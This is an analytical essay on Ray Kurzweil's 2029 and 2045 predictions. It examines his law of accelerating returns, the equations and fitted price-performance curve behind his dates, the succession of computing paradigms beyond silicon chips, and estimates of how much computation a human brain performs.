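# Kurzweil's Singularity and the hardware it needs: conventional chips or new kinds of computer

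## What Kurzweil predicts and what is in dispute

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and a technological Singularity to occur in 2045. He uses "Singularity" to mean a period of technical change too fast for people who have not enhanced their own minds to follow. He derives both dates largely from one trend, the exponential growth in how much computation a fixed sum of money buys. His readers disagree about what has to happen for that trend to continue, and about whether abundant, cheap computation would be enough to bring about what he describes.

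Kurzweil came to forecasting from engineering. By 1991 he had founded several companies that worked on pattern recognition, speech recognition and music synthesis. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* revisits an interview from that year in which he said he had expected computers to handle speech, music and pictures because a gradual "price/performance revolution of digital electronics" would make it affordable. The jacket of Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) gives his post at Google as Principal Researcher and AI Visionary, and Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) lists him as an adviser to Subsense, which works on connecting brains to computers.

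Kurzweil makes his argument in four main works. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicts human-level AI by 2029. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) sets out the general theory behind that prediction, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, improve exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the longest statement of the case, gives 2045 as the date of the Singularity. His 2024 book updates the evidence and keeps both dates.

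### What he means by the Singularity

Kurzweil treats human-level AI as a step before the Singularity. In the Q&A he wrote to accompany the 2005 book, he describes machines that match the range of human intelligence and tiny robots working inside human bodies and brains, then calls all of this "just the precursor". The machines would have access to their own design and would improve themselves in ever shorter cycles until technical progress outran unenhanced human understanding, which is the point he calls the Singularity. He set it at 2045 because he estimated that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

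The word "singularity" is a metaphor. In mathematics it means a point where a function has no defined value, such as when dividing by zero, and in physics it means the infinitely dense centre of a black hole. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth would look infinite to people living through it but would remain finite, and he repeated the point in 2024. Critics therefore have to show that growth will stop too early for his predictions to come true, not just that nothing physical grows to infinity.

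In 2024 Kurzweil defines the Singularity as people merging with AI, with nanotechnology connecting the brain to extra layers of artificial neurons in the cloud and giving people millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. His 2005 definition concerns the pace of change instead. The two are compatible, since in both books the merger is how people are supposed to keep up, but the later definition requires more hardware. Very fast research driven by machines might satisfy the 2005 definition even if nobody's brain were connected to a computer, while the 2024 definition also requires a working link between neurons and computers.

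Kurzweil's 2001 essay describes two older ideas similar to his own. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design the next generation of machines without human help. He described a mechanism but gave no date for it and no role to enhanced humans. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" in a 1986 novel and then in a 1993 paper for a symposium organised by NASA. In the paper, the arrival of entities with greater than human intelligence causes the singularity by setting off a runaway process. Kurzweil adopts Good's loop of self-improvement, but he places sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity, and he expects people to take part in the process, with their own intelligence growing along with that of the machines.

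Some people have recently begun to use "singularity" more loosely. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders believe the turning point has already come, with AI driving change faster than humans can keep up. This is close to Kurzweil's wording in 2005, but nothing in 2026 matches the scale he predicts, which is a billionfold multiple of all human intelligence and a millionfold enhancement of individual minds. From here on, "singularity" is used in Kurzweil's sense.

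### Whether he still holds to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil still stands by his predicted dates, though the evidence is clearer for the nearer one. On 7 April 2026 he told the HumanX conference in San Francisco that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI of roughly human breadth) would arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to Cha's *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것”* in the Korean daily Kukmin Ilbo. In January he had told Peter Diamandis much the same on the *Moonshots* podcast. TeamDay's summary of that conversation, *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, quotes him as saying "I still predict 2029" and adding that some people might be convinced in 2027 or 2028.

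His standard for human-level AI appears to have risen. In his 2005 book, he tied the date to the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. By 2026 he was asking for expertise across thousands of fields, which no one person has. A system could meet the older standard in 2029 and fail the newer one, so whether his prediction is judged correct may depend on which standard is used.

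Kurzweil's clearest statement on the later date is from 2024, when the host of the radio programme Science Friday asked whether the Singularity might come before 2045. "I'm sticking with that prediction", he answered. TeamDay also gives 2045 as his current date, but quotes a remark that seems to contradict it: "The next 10 years will get us to my definition of singularity". In that remark he was referring to people becoming a thousand times more intelligent, while in the 2024 book he writes of millions. If capability doubles every year, as he supposes, a thousandfold gain takes about ten years and a millionfold gain about twenty, so a thousandfold gain in the mid-2030s would be consistent with a millionfold gain around 2045. Kurzweil may have had that in mind, or he may have been speaking loosely. One remark on a podcast is weak evidence that he has changed a date he has defended for two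 decades.

### Transistors, chips and substrates

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A small voltage on one terminal determines whether current can flow between two others. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit whose output depends in a fixed way on its inputs. One kind of gate outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Enough gates together can add, compare and store numbers, and a computer runs every ordinary program as a long series of such operations.

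Early transistors were separate components that someone had to connect. An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and the wiring between them on one piece of silicon. Manufacturers print the pattern with light, a process called photolithography, and the finer they can print, the more transistors they can fit into the same area. Gordon Moore, who later ran the chip maker Intel, noticed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. This observation is called Moore's law, and the pace is usually given as a doubling about every two years.

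People also use "Moore's law" for other quantities. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil starts with the number of transistors, which doubles every 24 months. He adds that smaller circuits also run twice as fast because the electrons have less distance to travel, so computing power quadruples every 24 months, which is the same as doubling every year. In 2005 he gives a yearly doubling as the rate for Moore's law, but by then he is describing the price-performance of electronics (the computation per second that a fixed sum buys). Two readers can therefore agree on every measurement and disagree about whether Moore's law still holds, because one is thinking of the number of transistors and the other of price-performance.

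Kurzweil prefers to track speed per unit of cost because it captures improvements in computer design as well as in the size of components. His examples include parallel processing, in which many circuits work on a problem at once, and caches, which are small, fast memories that hold the data a processor is about to use. Both make a computer faster without changing what its transistors are made of.

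A computing substrate is the physical material in which a computation takes place. The same addition can run, step for step, on different substrates, such as electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes or silicon transistors. Kurzweil uses the word in this sense in 2005, when he imagines recreating a person's brain in "a more capable computing substrate" and goes on to describe circuits made from nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. A graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most current AI systems, is by contrast a new design in the old substrate, since it too consists of silicon transistors.

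### Three views of what the thesis requires

One view is that Kurzweil needs more of the hardware that already exists, and that because he extended the past trend in computer chips to 2045, his forecast is only as good as the chip industry's prospects. Quite different readers interpret him this way. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes the date of 2045 as "largely based on extrapolation from hardware". In *The Singularity has been postponed*, a review of the 2005 book written when it came out and republished in October 2026, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) names Moore's law as the key to the claim that computers will overtake the human mind. TechRadar makes a milder version of the point, describing Kurzweil's framing in 1991 as "economics over breakthroughs".

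None of the three examples is as clear as it looks. In the reconstruction by AI Impacts, the argument multiplies the computation that a thousand dollars will buy by the world's yearly spending on computing, and compares the product with the capacity of all human brains. The calculation takes a price as its input and would give the same result whether silicon or something else delivered that price. Quiggin goes on to report Kurzweil's reply to the worry that transistors cannot shrink forever, which is that new kinds of computing based on quantum effects will displace today's chips, just as transistors displaced vacuum tubes. Both texts support the claim that Kurzweil extrapolates from hardware, but they support the claim that he extrapolates from existing hardware much less well.

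Kurzweil's thesis can also be read as a bet on a succession of technologies. He calls each way of building computers a paradigm, and counts the integrated circuit as the fifth. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would "die a dignified death no later than the year 2019", because by then the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, but he expected computing to keep growing. In 2024 he still described the shrinking of transistors as one manifestation of a broader law, which he expects to hold after transistors reach their physical limits and new technologies succeed them. This is evidence against reading him as projecting the progress of silicon chips, since he expected that progress to end at least ten years before the first of his two dates.

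Inventions nobody has yet made seem a weak basis for a date, but Kurzweil has an answer. He concedes that no one can predict which project, company or design will succeed. In the 2005 questions and answers, he compares technology to a gas. The path of one molecule is practically impossible to predict, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably, because the irregularities average out. Readers need to know what will replace the silicon chip only if they reject this comparison. It is more convincing for small improvements than for changes of substrate. Thousands of engineering projects are under way at any time, and their successes and failures may well average out, but five paradigms in about a century is a small number from which to expect smooth behaviour.

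Many other critics argue that hardware is not enough, because a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing intelligent until someone knows what software to run on it. Kurzweil agrees. In a passage from the 2005 book quoted by AI Impacts, he calls computational capacity "necessary but not sufficient", and he remarks in the questions and answers that the controversy had moved from hardware to algorithms since 1999. He disagrees with these critics about timing. He expected the study of the brain to provide the necessary understanding during the 2020s, at about the time the hardware became cheap, but they see no reason why the two should arrive together. More radical critics doubt that a digital computer is the right kind of machine for the purpose, however fast it is and whatever software it runs.

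Kurzweil's 2024 redefinition raises another doubt of this kind. The philosopher Susan Schneider, quoted alongside him in Fortune on merging with machines, warns that after enough radical changes the enhanced person may no longer be the one who chose the enhancement. If she is right, a procedure could multiply the intelligence in someone's head a millionfold and still not give that person what Kurzweil promises. This problem would remain whether the hardware was faster conventional chips or a new kind of computer.

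### Three separate questions

Much of the argument about Kurzweil goes wrong because people use evidence about one of three questions to answer another. The first is what he wrote, which can be answered from his texts even if all his forecasts fail. The second is what human-level AI needs, which is a question for engineering and cognitive science. He could be wrong about that and still have predicted the right year. The third is what the Singularity of 2045 needs, which depends partly on which of his definitions one uses.

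Kurzweil's claims about 2029 and 2045 are easy to confuse because, as AI Impacts observes, they appear to share a justification. Both match a level of machine computation to a level of human intelligence and predict the year when the trend will reach it. But the 2045 claim requires far more computation. If price-performance doubled every year, as Kurzweil assumes, it would grow by a factor of 2^16, or about 65,000, in the sixteen years between the two dates. If it doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law in its narrow sense, the factor would be 2^8, or 256. Building a human-level machine with ordinary chips in 2029 would therefore not establish that those chips could provide enough computation for the 2045 prediction. The merger of humans and machines also requires robots the size of blood cells, which Kurzweil expects to reach the brain through its capillaries and connect it to machines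 outside the body. Cheaper computation alone would not produce these robots.

The two predictions also leave different amounts of time for new hardware. A computing technology still in the laboratory in 2026 had about three years to affect the arrival of human-level AI, which Kurzweil predicts for 2029, and nineteen to affect the Singularity, which he predicts for 2045. Someone could consistently believe that Kurzweil was counting on new substrates all along, that human-level AI will not need them, and that his Singularity will.

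## The law of accelerating returns and its equations

Kurzweil expects something to replace the flat silicon chip because of the law of accelerating returns. In his 2001 essay of that name, he states the law in six short points and then turns it into a small mathematical model of computing. The model produces a curve, and he reads his dates for cheap computing off it. One has to follow the steps from the points to the curve to see how far those dates depend on new hardware.

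### The premises

The law starts from the idea that each stage produces tools that help create the next. Kurzweil applies this to biology, where DNA gave evolution a way to record its results, and to technology, which he regards as a continuation of biological evolution. In a 2002 talk published by the website Edge, he gave computer design as an example. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. By 2002, a designer set a few high-level parameters, and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

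Spending adds another feedback loop. As computing gets cheaper, it becomes worth spending more on, and the extra money speeds up the next round of improvement. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

He then has to explain how growth can continue when every particular technology runs into a limit. His answer is that each paradigm follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then very rapid growth, then a levelling off. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic equation, which Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, writes as

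X′ = r(K − X)X

where X is the level reached so far, X′ its rate of change, r a growth constant and K the ceiling. While X is far below K the bracket hardly changes and growth is nearly exponential. As X approaches K the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

When a paradigm nears its limit, a new one takes over and starts its own S-curve. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) says that pressure builds as the old method matures, and research money flows to possible successors. By the time the old method stalls, one of them is usually already in use in some niche. In his example, engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further and still maintain a vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil calls the overall growth a "cascade of S-curves".

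Kurzweil anticipates the objection that exponential growth always exhausts its resources, as rabbits did in Australia. He replies that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: the order it has already built up, which supplies better tools, and the variety of its surroundings, which supplies new options. This is a fair answer to the worry that engineers will run out of ideas, but a weaker one to worries about atoms, energy or factory costs. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but puts it a couple of centuries away.

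### Five paradigms and 49 machines

Kurzweil counts five paradigms so far and gives an example of each. Electromechanical calculators processed the 1890 United States census. Relay machines followed during the Second World War, then vacuum-tube computers such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. The first space launches used machines built from separate transistors, and the personal computer Kurzweil used to dictate the essay ran on integrated circuits.

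He plotted 49 "famous" calculators and computers from across the twentieth century to show that growth had continued across all five. The plot showed how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but the points curved upwards. He estimated that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

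Others have also found acceleration. *What Next?*, an address on research goals in information technology, divides the record into three periods, with a doubling every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with discrete electronics, and every year since 1985. A working paper by Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six long series on storing, moving and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and rejected plain exponential growth in all six. The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. Over the forty years from 1910 to 1950, a doubling every three years multiplies price-performance about 10,000 times, while a doubling every seven years multiplies it about 50 times. According to MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Kurzweil and the researcher Ilkka Tuomi disagreed over these data partly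 because Kurzweil used the word "exponential" much more loosely.

A smooth upward curve and three straight lines of increasing steepness can fit much the same data, but they suggest different causes. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies in which individual technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. That percentage varies widely between technologies, from 3.1 to 65 percent in the work cited by *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018). If computing follows this pattern, it accelerated in the twentieth century because people switched to technologies that improved faster, and it would need another such switch to accelerate again. New hardware would then matter more to Kurzweil's forecast than his equations suggest, because in the equations the acceleration comes from spending.

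### From the premises to a formula

The model has three variables to begin with. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

V = C₁·W

W = C₂·∫V dt

Differentiating the second line and substituting the first gives

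dW/dt = C₁·C₂·W

Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is the definition of exponential growth. The solution is W = W₀·e^(C₁·C₂·t), where W₀ is the knowledge available at the start, and V grows in step with it. Both double every ln 2/(C₁·C₂) years. Kurzweil calls this "a regular Moore's Law". (Strictly, his integral starts from nothing, and with no knowledge at the start there would never be any. The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), fixes this by including W₀.)

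Since his data curve upwards, he adds N, the amount spent on computation, and lets it grow exponentially at a rate g. New knowledge now depends on total computation, which is spending times the power each dollar buys:

N = N₀·e^(g·t)

dW/dt = C₂·N·V = C₁·C₂·N₀·e^(g·t)·W

W = W₀·exp[(C₁·C₂·N₀/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1)]

The exponent in the last line is itself an exponential function of time, so this is a double exponential.

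The 2001 essay ends the derivation differently, with V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), and its exponent grows only as the square of time. Its growth rate therefore rises by the same amount each year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. Kurzweil gives the correct solution in the 2005 appendix. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), which looks for a law of progress in 800 years of small arms, fits the two formulas as separate models and attributes the double exponential to Kurzweil.

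### The fitted curve

The slip does not affect his dates, because he takes them from a curve fitted to the historical data, and that curve is a true double exponential. In calculations per second (cps) per $1,000, it is

10^(6.00·(20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 1900, the formula gives 10 to the power 6 − 11, or 10⁻⁵ cps, so $1,000 bought about one calculation every 28 hours. The growth rate increases by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, over a century. The table below applies the formula to other years, and its last column gives the doubling time in each year.

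| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2001 | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

In the essay, Kurzweil estimates the capacity of one human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ cps and of all human brains together at 2 × 10²⁶. He predicts that $1,000 will buy the first amount around 2023 and the second around 2049, and that the price of each will fall to one cent by 2037 and 2059 respectively. The formula reproduces all four dates to within a year. In 2005 he halved his figure for the brain but kept the $1,000 dates, which is reasonable because a factor of two shifts them by less than a year at these rates of growth.

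Using the wrong formula would have changed Kurzweil's dates. A t² curve drawn through the same values for 1900, 1950 and 2000 is hard to tell apart from his on twentieth-century data. On that curve, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one human brain in about 2027 and of all human brains in about 2060, the second date being eleven years later than on his curve.

A more serious difficulty is that the curve does not match the model if spending grows as Kurzweil expects. In the model, the growth rate of knowledge is C₁·C₂·N, so it rises in direct proportion to spending. On the fitted curve, the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 in a century. For the model to explain the curve, spending on computation would have had to rise by the same factor, or about 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil expects much faster growth. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, yearly spending rises from over $10¹¹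 in 2005 to $10¹² by 2030. Under his equations, a tenfold rise in spending would shorten a doubling time of one year to about five weeks, but his curve has a doubling time of ten months in 2030.

So most of the extra money must be going into something the equations leave out, presumably the rising difficulty of each improvement. Sandberg mentions an extreme version of this, Rescher's law, under which the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of investment. The double exponential may still describe the past well, but Kurzweil got it by fitting a curve to data. His explanation of why computing accelerates does not produce that curve with realistic spending.

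He also makes the broader claim that the rate of progress in technology as a whole doubles every decade. His computing curve cannot be evidence for this claim, because its growth rate doubles only about every 57 years. The claim is the source of his often repeated figure of 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives roughly that figure, with the first decade worth 20 years, the second 40, and so on. If the rate instead rises continuously, the total is about 15,000.

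The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that such reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd", but his objection applies to Kurzweil's loose arithmetic and not to the exponential law itself. Kurzweil had said that progress equal to the whole twentieth century's would take fourteen years and then only seven. Bess continues the series. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, equal amounts of progress take about 12.5 years, then 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4, and the total never converges on a date. A better complaint is that nobody has a unit for progress in general. Sandberg recounts how Theodore Modis collected major turning points in evolution and history and found that they best fitted one enormous S-curve, with the present about halfway up. Kurzweil replotted the same data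 and found a doubling every decade.

### Why the model stops short of infinity

Kurzweil describes V = C₁·W as conservative, because in practice innovations multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit and a better processor design each double speed, together they quadruple it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already made the bolder assumption in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which sets V = exp(W), so that every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power. If people add to knowledge at a constant rate, computing power grows exponentially. If computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, computing power becomes infinite in a finite time.

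Moravec thought his assumption too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it step by step. The solution still reached infinity in finite time with V = W², and stopped doing so only with V = W, Kurzweil's assumption. In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) finds that knowledge also reaches infinity in finite time if it grows in proportion to any power of itself slightly above one.

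In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil replies that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and that the data match a double exponential. He offers a second derivation, in which knowledge also benefits from a network effect. He argues that a network of n users is worth n·log n, because doubling its size makes it more useful to each user but not twice as useful. Adding a term of that shape gives dW/dt = W + W·ln W, whose solution is again a double exponential and stays finite.

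Sandberg questions how Kurzweil's model treats spending. N grows at a steady rate regardless of W, though one would expect better technology to enlarge the economy that pays for computers. Any such feedback would bring the infinity back. Sandberg does not take this as a refutation, because he thinks an infinity in a growth model usually marks the point where some neglected factor takes over. Still, the equations give enormous but finite growth only because Kurzweil chose assumptions that keep it finite, and small, easily defensible changes to those assumptions give quite different futures.

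### No term for the hardware

The complete model contains V, W, N and t. None of them stands for the material a computer is made of or the physical principle it works by, and no quantity sets a ceiling, as K does in the logistic equation. The equations therefore leave out the S-curves that Kurzweil describes in words. To represent them, he would need a ceiling for each paradigm and a rule for when the next paradigm arrives and how much higher its ceiling is. Without ceilings, growth in the model cannot stall, so Kurzweil assumes that each new paradigm will arrive to prevent a stall and cannot derive this from the equations.

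Growth models can include such limits. Sandberg describes one in which a city's returns increase with its size, so it grows faster and faster until it runs short of resources. It then collapses unless an innovation resets the limit. To keep growing, the city needs innovations at ever shorter intervals. The model does not explain where the innovations come from either.

If W covers knowledge about every kind of computer, including kinds that nobody has yet built, as a defender of Kurzweil might say, then V = C₁·W implies that a given amount of new knowledge about, say, carbon nanotubes lowers the price of computing as much as the same amount of knowledge about silicon. Sceptics doubt this. A laboratory can learn a great deal about a device that never becomes cheap to manufacture.

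### The factor of 100

Kurzweil's numbers do depart from ordinary chips at one point, which he explains in a note. His figures up to 2000 are for the calculations of actual machines. From 2000 on, he writes, they assume "neural net connection calculations", the operations needed to imitate the connections between neurons. He expects these operations to make up most of computing eventually, and takes them to be at least 100 times cheaper than the calculations of a conventional processor such as a Pentium, particularly on digitally controlled analogue electronics.

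An analogue circuit represents a number by a physical quantity such as a voltage, while a digital circuit uses a string of ones and zeros. Kurzweil says a few transistors can perform a calculation in analogue form that would take thousands or tens of thousands in digital form. He points to chips by Carver Mead at Caltech that imitate neural circuits in this way. These chips depart from conventional digital computing, but they are still integrated circuits, so the saving comes from using transistors differently and does not require a replacement for the transistor.

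Kurzweil equates the factor of 100 with about six years of progress in 2001 and less later on. That is roughly right for a quantity that doubles every year, since 100 is between six and seven doublings. How the factor enters the curve is less clear, because the formula runs smoothly through 2000, while a switch to calculations 100 times cheaper should make it jump by two powers of ten. Most likely, the factor is an allowance, so that conventional chips could fall up to 100 times short of the curve and Kurzweil would still count his projection as met. On that interpretation, $1,000 of conventional calculation would match one brain in about 2029 or 2030 instead of 2023, and all human brains in 2053 or 2054 instead of 2049. The 2005 appendix repeats the formula and the dates for $1,000 without mentioning the factor.

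### What Kurzweil's text claims

Kurzweil fits a curve to the past price of computing and extends it, so it is correct to read his method as extrapolation from hardware. But he is extending a trend in computing as a whole, not the progress of silicon chips. The curve covers four paradigms that came before the chip, and he writes in the essay that his observations "do not rely merely on an assumption of the continuation of Moore's law". His dates of 2023 and 2049 also fall after the end he forecast for Moore's law, so by his own account, meeting them requires a successor technology.

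He was less definite about what the successor would be. In *Law of Accelerating Returns*, a collection of extracts that includes his 1999 book, he lists nanotube, optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing as "waiting in the wings". In 2001 he found it "obvious" that the sixth paradigm would use the third dimension, and his candidates included three-dimensional silicon chips. In the Kurzweil Library's *Internet Insight* (2002), he named three-dimensional molecular computing as the sixth paradigm. Silicon stacked in layers would fit the 2001 description but hardly the 2002 one. The equations would give the same dates for any successor that kept the price falling on schedule.

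The essay also predicted that supercomputers would match the capacity of one human brain by 2010, well within the lifetime Kurzweil gave to Moore's law. The first machine with enough raw power for human-level AI would therefore use conventional chips. He needed the technology that succeeded them to make that much power cheap, and then to multiply it until $1,000 bought the equivalent of all human brains.

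The essay supports a reading between the two usual ones. Kurzweil extrapolates the price of computing and trusts that some technology will make that price possible. He believes that new kinds of computer will be part of the solution, but his calculation does not depend on them.

### From four replacements to a fifth

Kurzweil says that new paradigms have kept computing growing "at least four times". His argument depends on whether those past replacements are good grounds for expecting another.

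Particle accelerators have followed a similar pattern, which helps Kurzweil's case. *Big and Small* (2010) describes their energy from 1930 onwards. Each type of accelerator improved exponentially up to a ceiling, and then a new type took over. The envelope of all the curves was also exponential, rising by a factor of 10¹⁰ in 60 years. Kurzweil can also point to a mechanism. Demand for computing continues when a technology stalls, so anyone with a promising alternative can expect investment, and the alternatives exist years before anyone needs them.

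But the accelerators also show that such a run can end. Their energy had long grown tenfold every six years. The Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, and no later machine has exceeded its energy. At the old pace, energies would have risen about a thousandfold by 2026. Physicists still want higher energies, but demand and a long record of successful replacements were not enough to sustain the growth.

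The four past replacements of one computing technology by another are a small sample, and they differ in kind. Electromechanical calculators and relay machines both work by moving parts. Integrated circuits use the same kind of switch as computers built from separate transistors, but the switches are made and connected differently. Only the moves from relays to vacuum tubes and from tubes to transistors clearly introduced a new physical principle, and the second happened more than sixty years ago. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for the chance that an unbroken run will continue, gives 83 percent after four successes and 75 percent after two. Those odds are good, but the rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. Earlier replacements gave engineers switches they could keep shrinking for decades, while the next must take over from switches that Kurzweil expected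 to be a few atoms wide.

A chart of computing in the twentieth century also has a selection problem, because it includes the technologies that won and omits the contenders that failed. *Cold numbers* (2019), for example, treats superconducting computers as a would-be alternative paradigm that was in its infancy when semiconductors were becoming dominant, and semiconductors still dominate. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (Etiemble, 2022) reviews digital electronics since the 1960s and finds that some obstacles led to a new technology while others led only to refinements of the old one. It concludes that a newcomer must perform at least ten times better to displace an established technology, and that cost, space, power and the ability to scale up also count. A technology can be ready for use and still fall far short of that standard. However, refinement could serve Kurzweil's purposes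 as well as replacement if it kept the price of computing falling fast enough.

Some critics object to the status Kurzweil gives the law. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that it began as a reflection on computer hardware and became a claim about the purpose built into the universe, with the Singularity as humanity's "destiny". Such a law could be defended against any setback, since a stalled technology would only show that the next one is due. The price curve is a better claim because it gives a number for every year that can be checked and found wrong.

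The inference is weakest on timing. Even if a successor to the chip is bound to come eventually, Kurzweil's dates require it to arrive before slowing progress in chips puts computing behind his curve. The one transition he describes in detail took about thirteen years, from the invention of the transistor around 1947 until it replaced the vacuum tube around 1960. He wrote in 2001 that nanotube circuits were already working in laboratories. At the transistor's pace, they would have reached mainstream computers by about 2014, but they did not. Such a delay does not contradict the law as a claim about the long run, but each year that computing prices stay flat before the successor arrives delays his predicted dates by a year.

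## How much computing the two dates call for

To get dates from a curve of computing prices, Kurzweil had to decide how much computing was enough. For human-level AI he chose the capacity of one human brain, and for the Singularity a billion times the capacity of all human brains together. Both amounts depend on his estimate of a single brain's capacity.

### One brain

The brain's nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another across connections called synapses. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse to its connections, and each connection makes the next neuron a little more or a little less likely to fire. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil counts each such event at each connection as one calculation:

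10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ cps

He calls the result conservatively high, and the last factor supports this. A neuron needs about five milliseconds to reset after firing, so it can fire at most about 200 times a second, and most neurons fire far less often. If neurons fired once per second on average, the product would be 10¹⁴.

By 2005 Kurzweil was also making estimates from parts of the nervous system that engineers had already imitated in software. He noted how much computation each imitation needed and scaled it up to the whole brain. One of these estimates, based on the retina, is Moravec's. The retina's image-processing layer detects about ten million edges and movements a second. Moravec judged from his work on robot vision that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each of them, or a billion instructions per second in all.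 The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons in that layer, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Lloyd Watts, who built software models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ cps. The regions responsible hold about a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so his figure also implies 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ cps, and at that rate the whole brain would need 10¹⁵.

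Kurzweil rounded these figures up to 10¹⁶ to be safe. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) says a functional equivalent of all the brain's regions requires that much, and mentions that some estimates are 100 times lower.

The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because each depends on the assumption that the rest of the brain needs as much computation, per gram or per neuron, as the part researchers had modeled. Researchers model the parts they understand best, which tend to handle the senses or movement. If planning or language takes more computation per neuron than detecting edges in an image, all the estimates are too low.

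Kurzweil gives a higher figure, 10¹⁹ cps, for copying a particular person's memories and personality into a machine, which he thinks might require simulating individual neurons and even parts of neurons. He again starts from about 10¹⁶ signals per second, but allows 1,000 calculations for each because the branches of a neuron combine their inputs in complicated ways. He counts the same neurons and connections as before, so the extra factor of 1,000 comes entirely from his judgement about how much biological detail matters.

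Later work tends to support his lower figure. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. One method adds up the computing needed to model the signals between neurons and the changes involved in learning. It gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind used in scientific computing. In his summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given suitable software. He thinks it unlikely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

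Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ lies inside Carlsmith's range and is ten times the level that Carlsmith thinks is probably sufficient. That is a good result for an estimate made by multiplying three round numbers. But the range spans a factor of 10,000, or 13 years of progress if price-performance doubles every year.

Kurzweil does not think this uncertainty matters much. In the 2005 book he says that if his brain estimate were too low by a factor of 1,000, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A factor of a million would delay it by about fifteen years and a factor of a billion by about 21. This is a fair point if computing power keeps growing exponentially, but if growth stops at a physical limit, a larger requirement may never be met.

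A count of calculations also leaves out the movement of data. A synapse stores its own strength, whereas a conventional processor has to fetch that number from a separate memory before using it. A contributor to the online discussion *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* considers a model with 10¹⁴ connections that needs about one byte of memory traffic per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card can move about 10¹² bytes a second, so by this estimate the model needs about 100 cards, although far fewer could do the arithmetic. Programs can avoid much of the traffic by fetching a number once and using it for many calculations, as AI companies do when they serve many users at once. A single artificial brain that thinks one thought at a time could reuse numbers less often.

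### The trillion calculations per second

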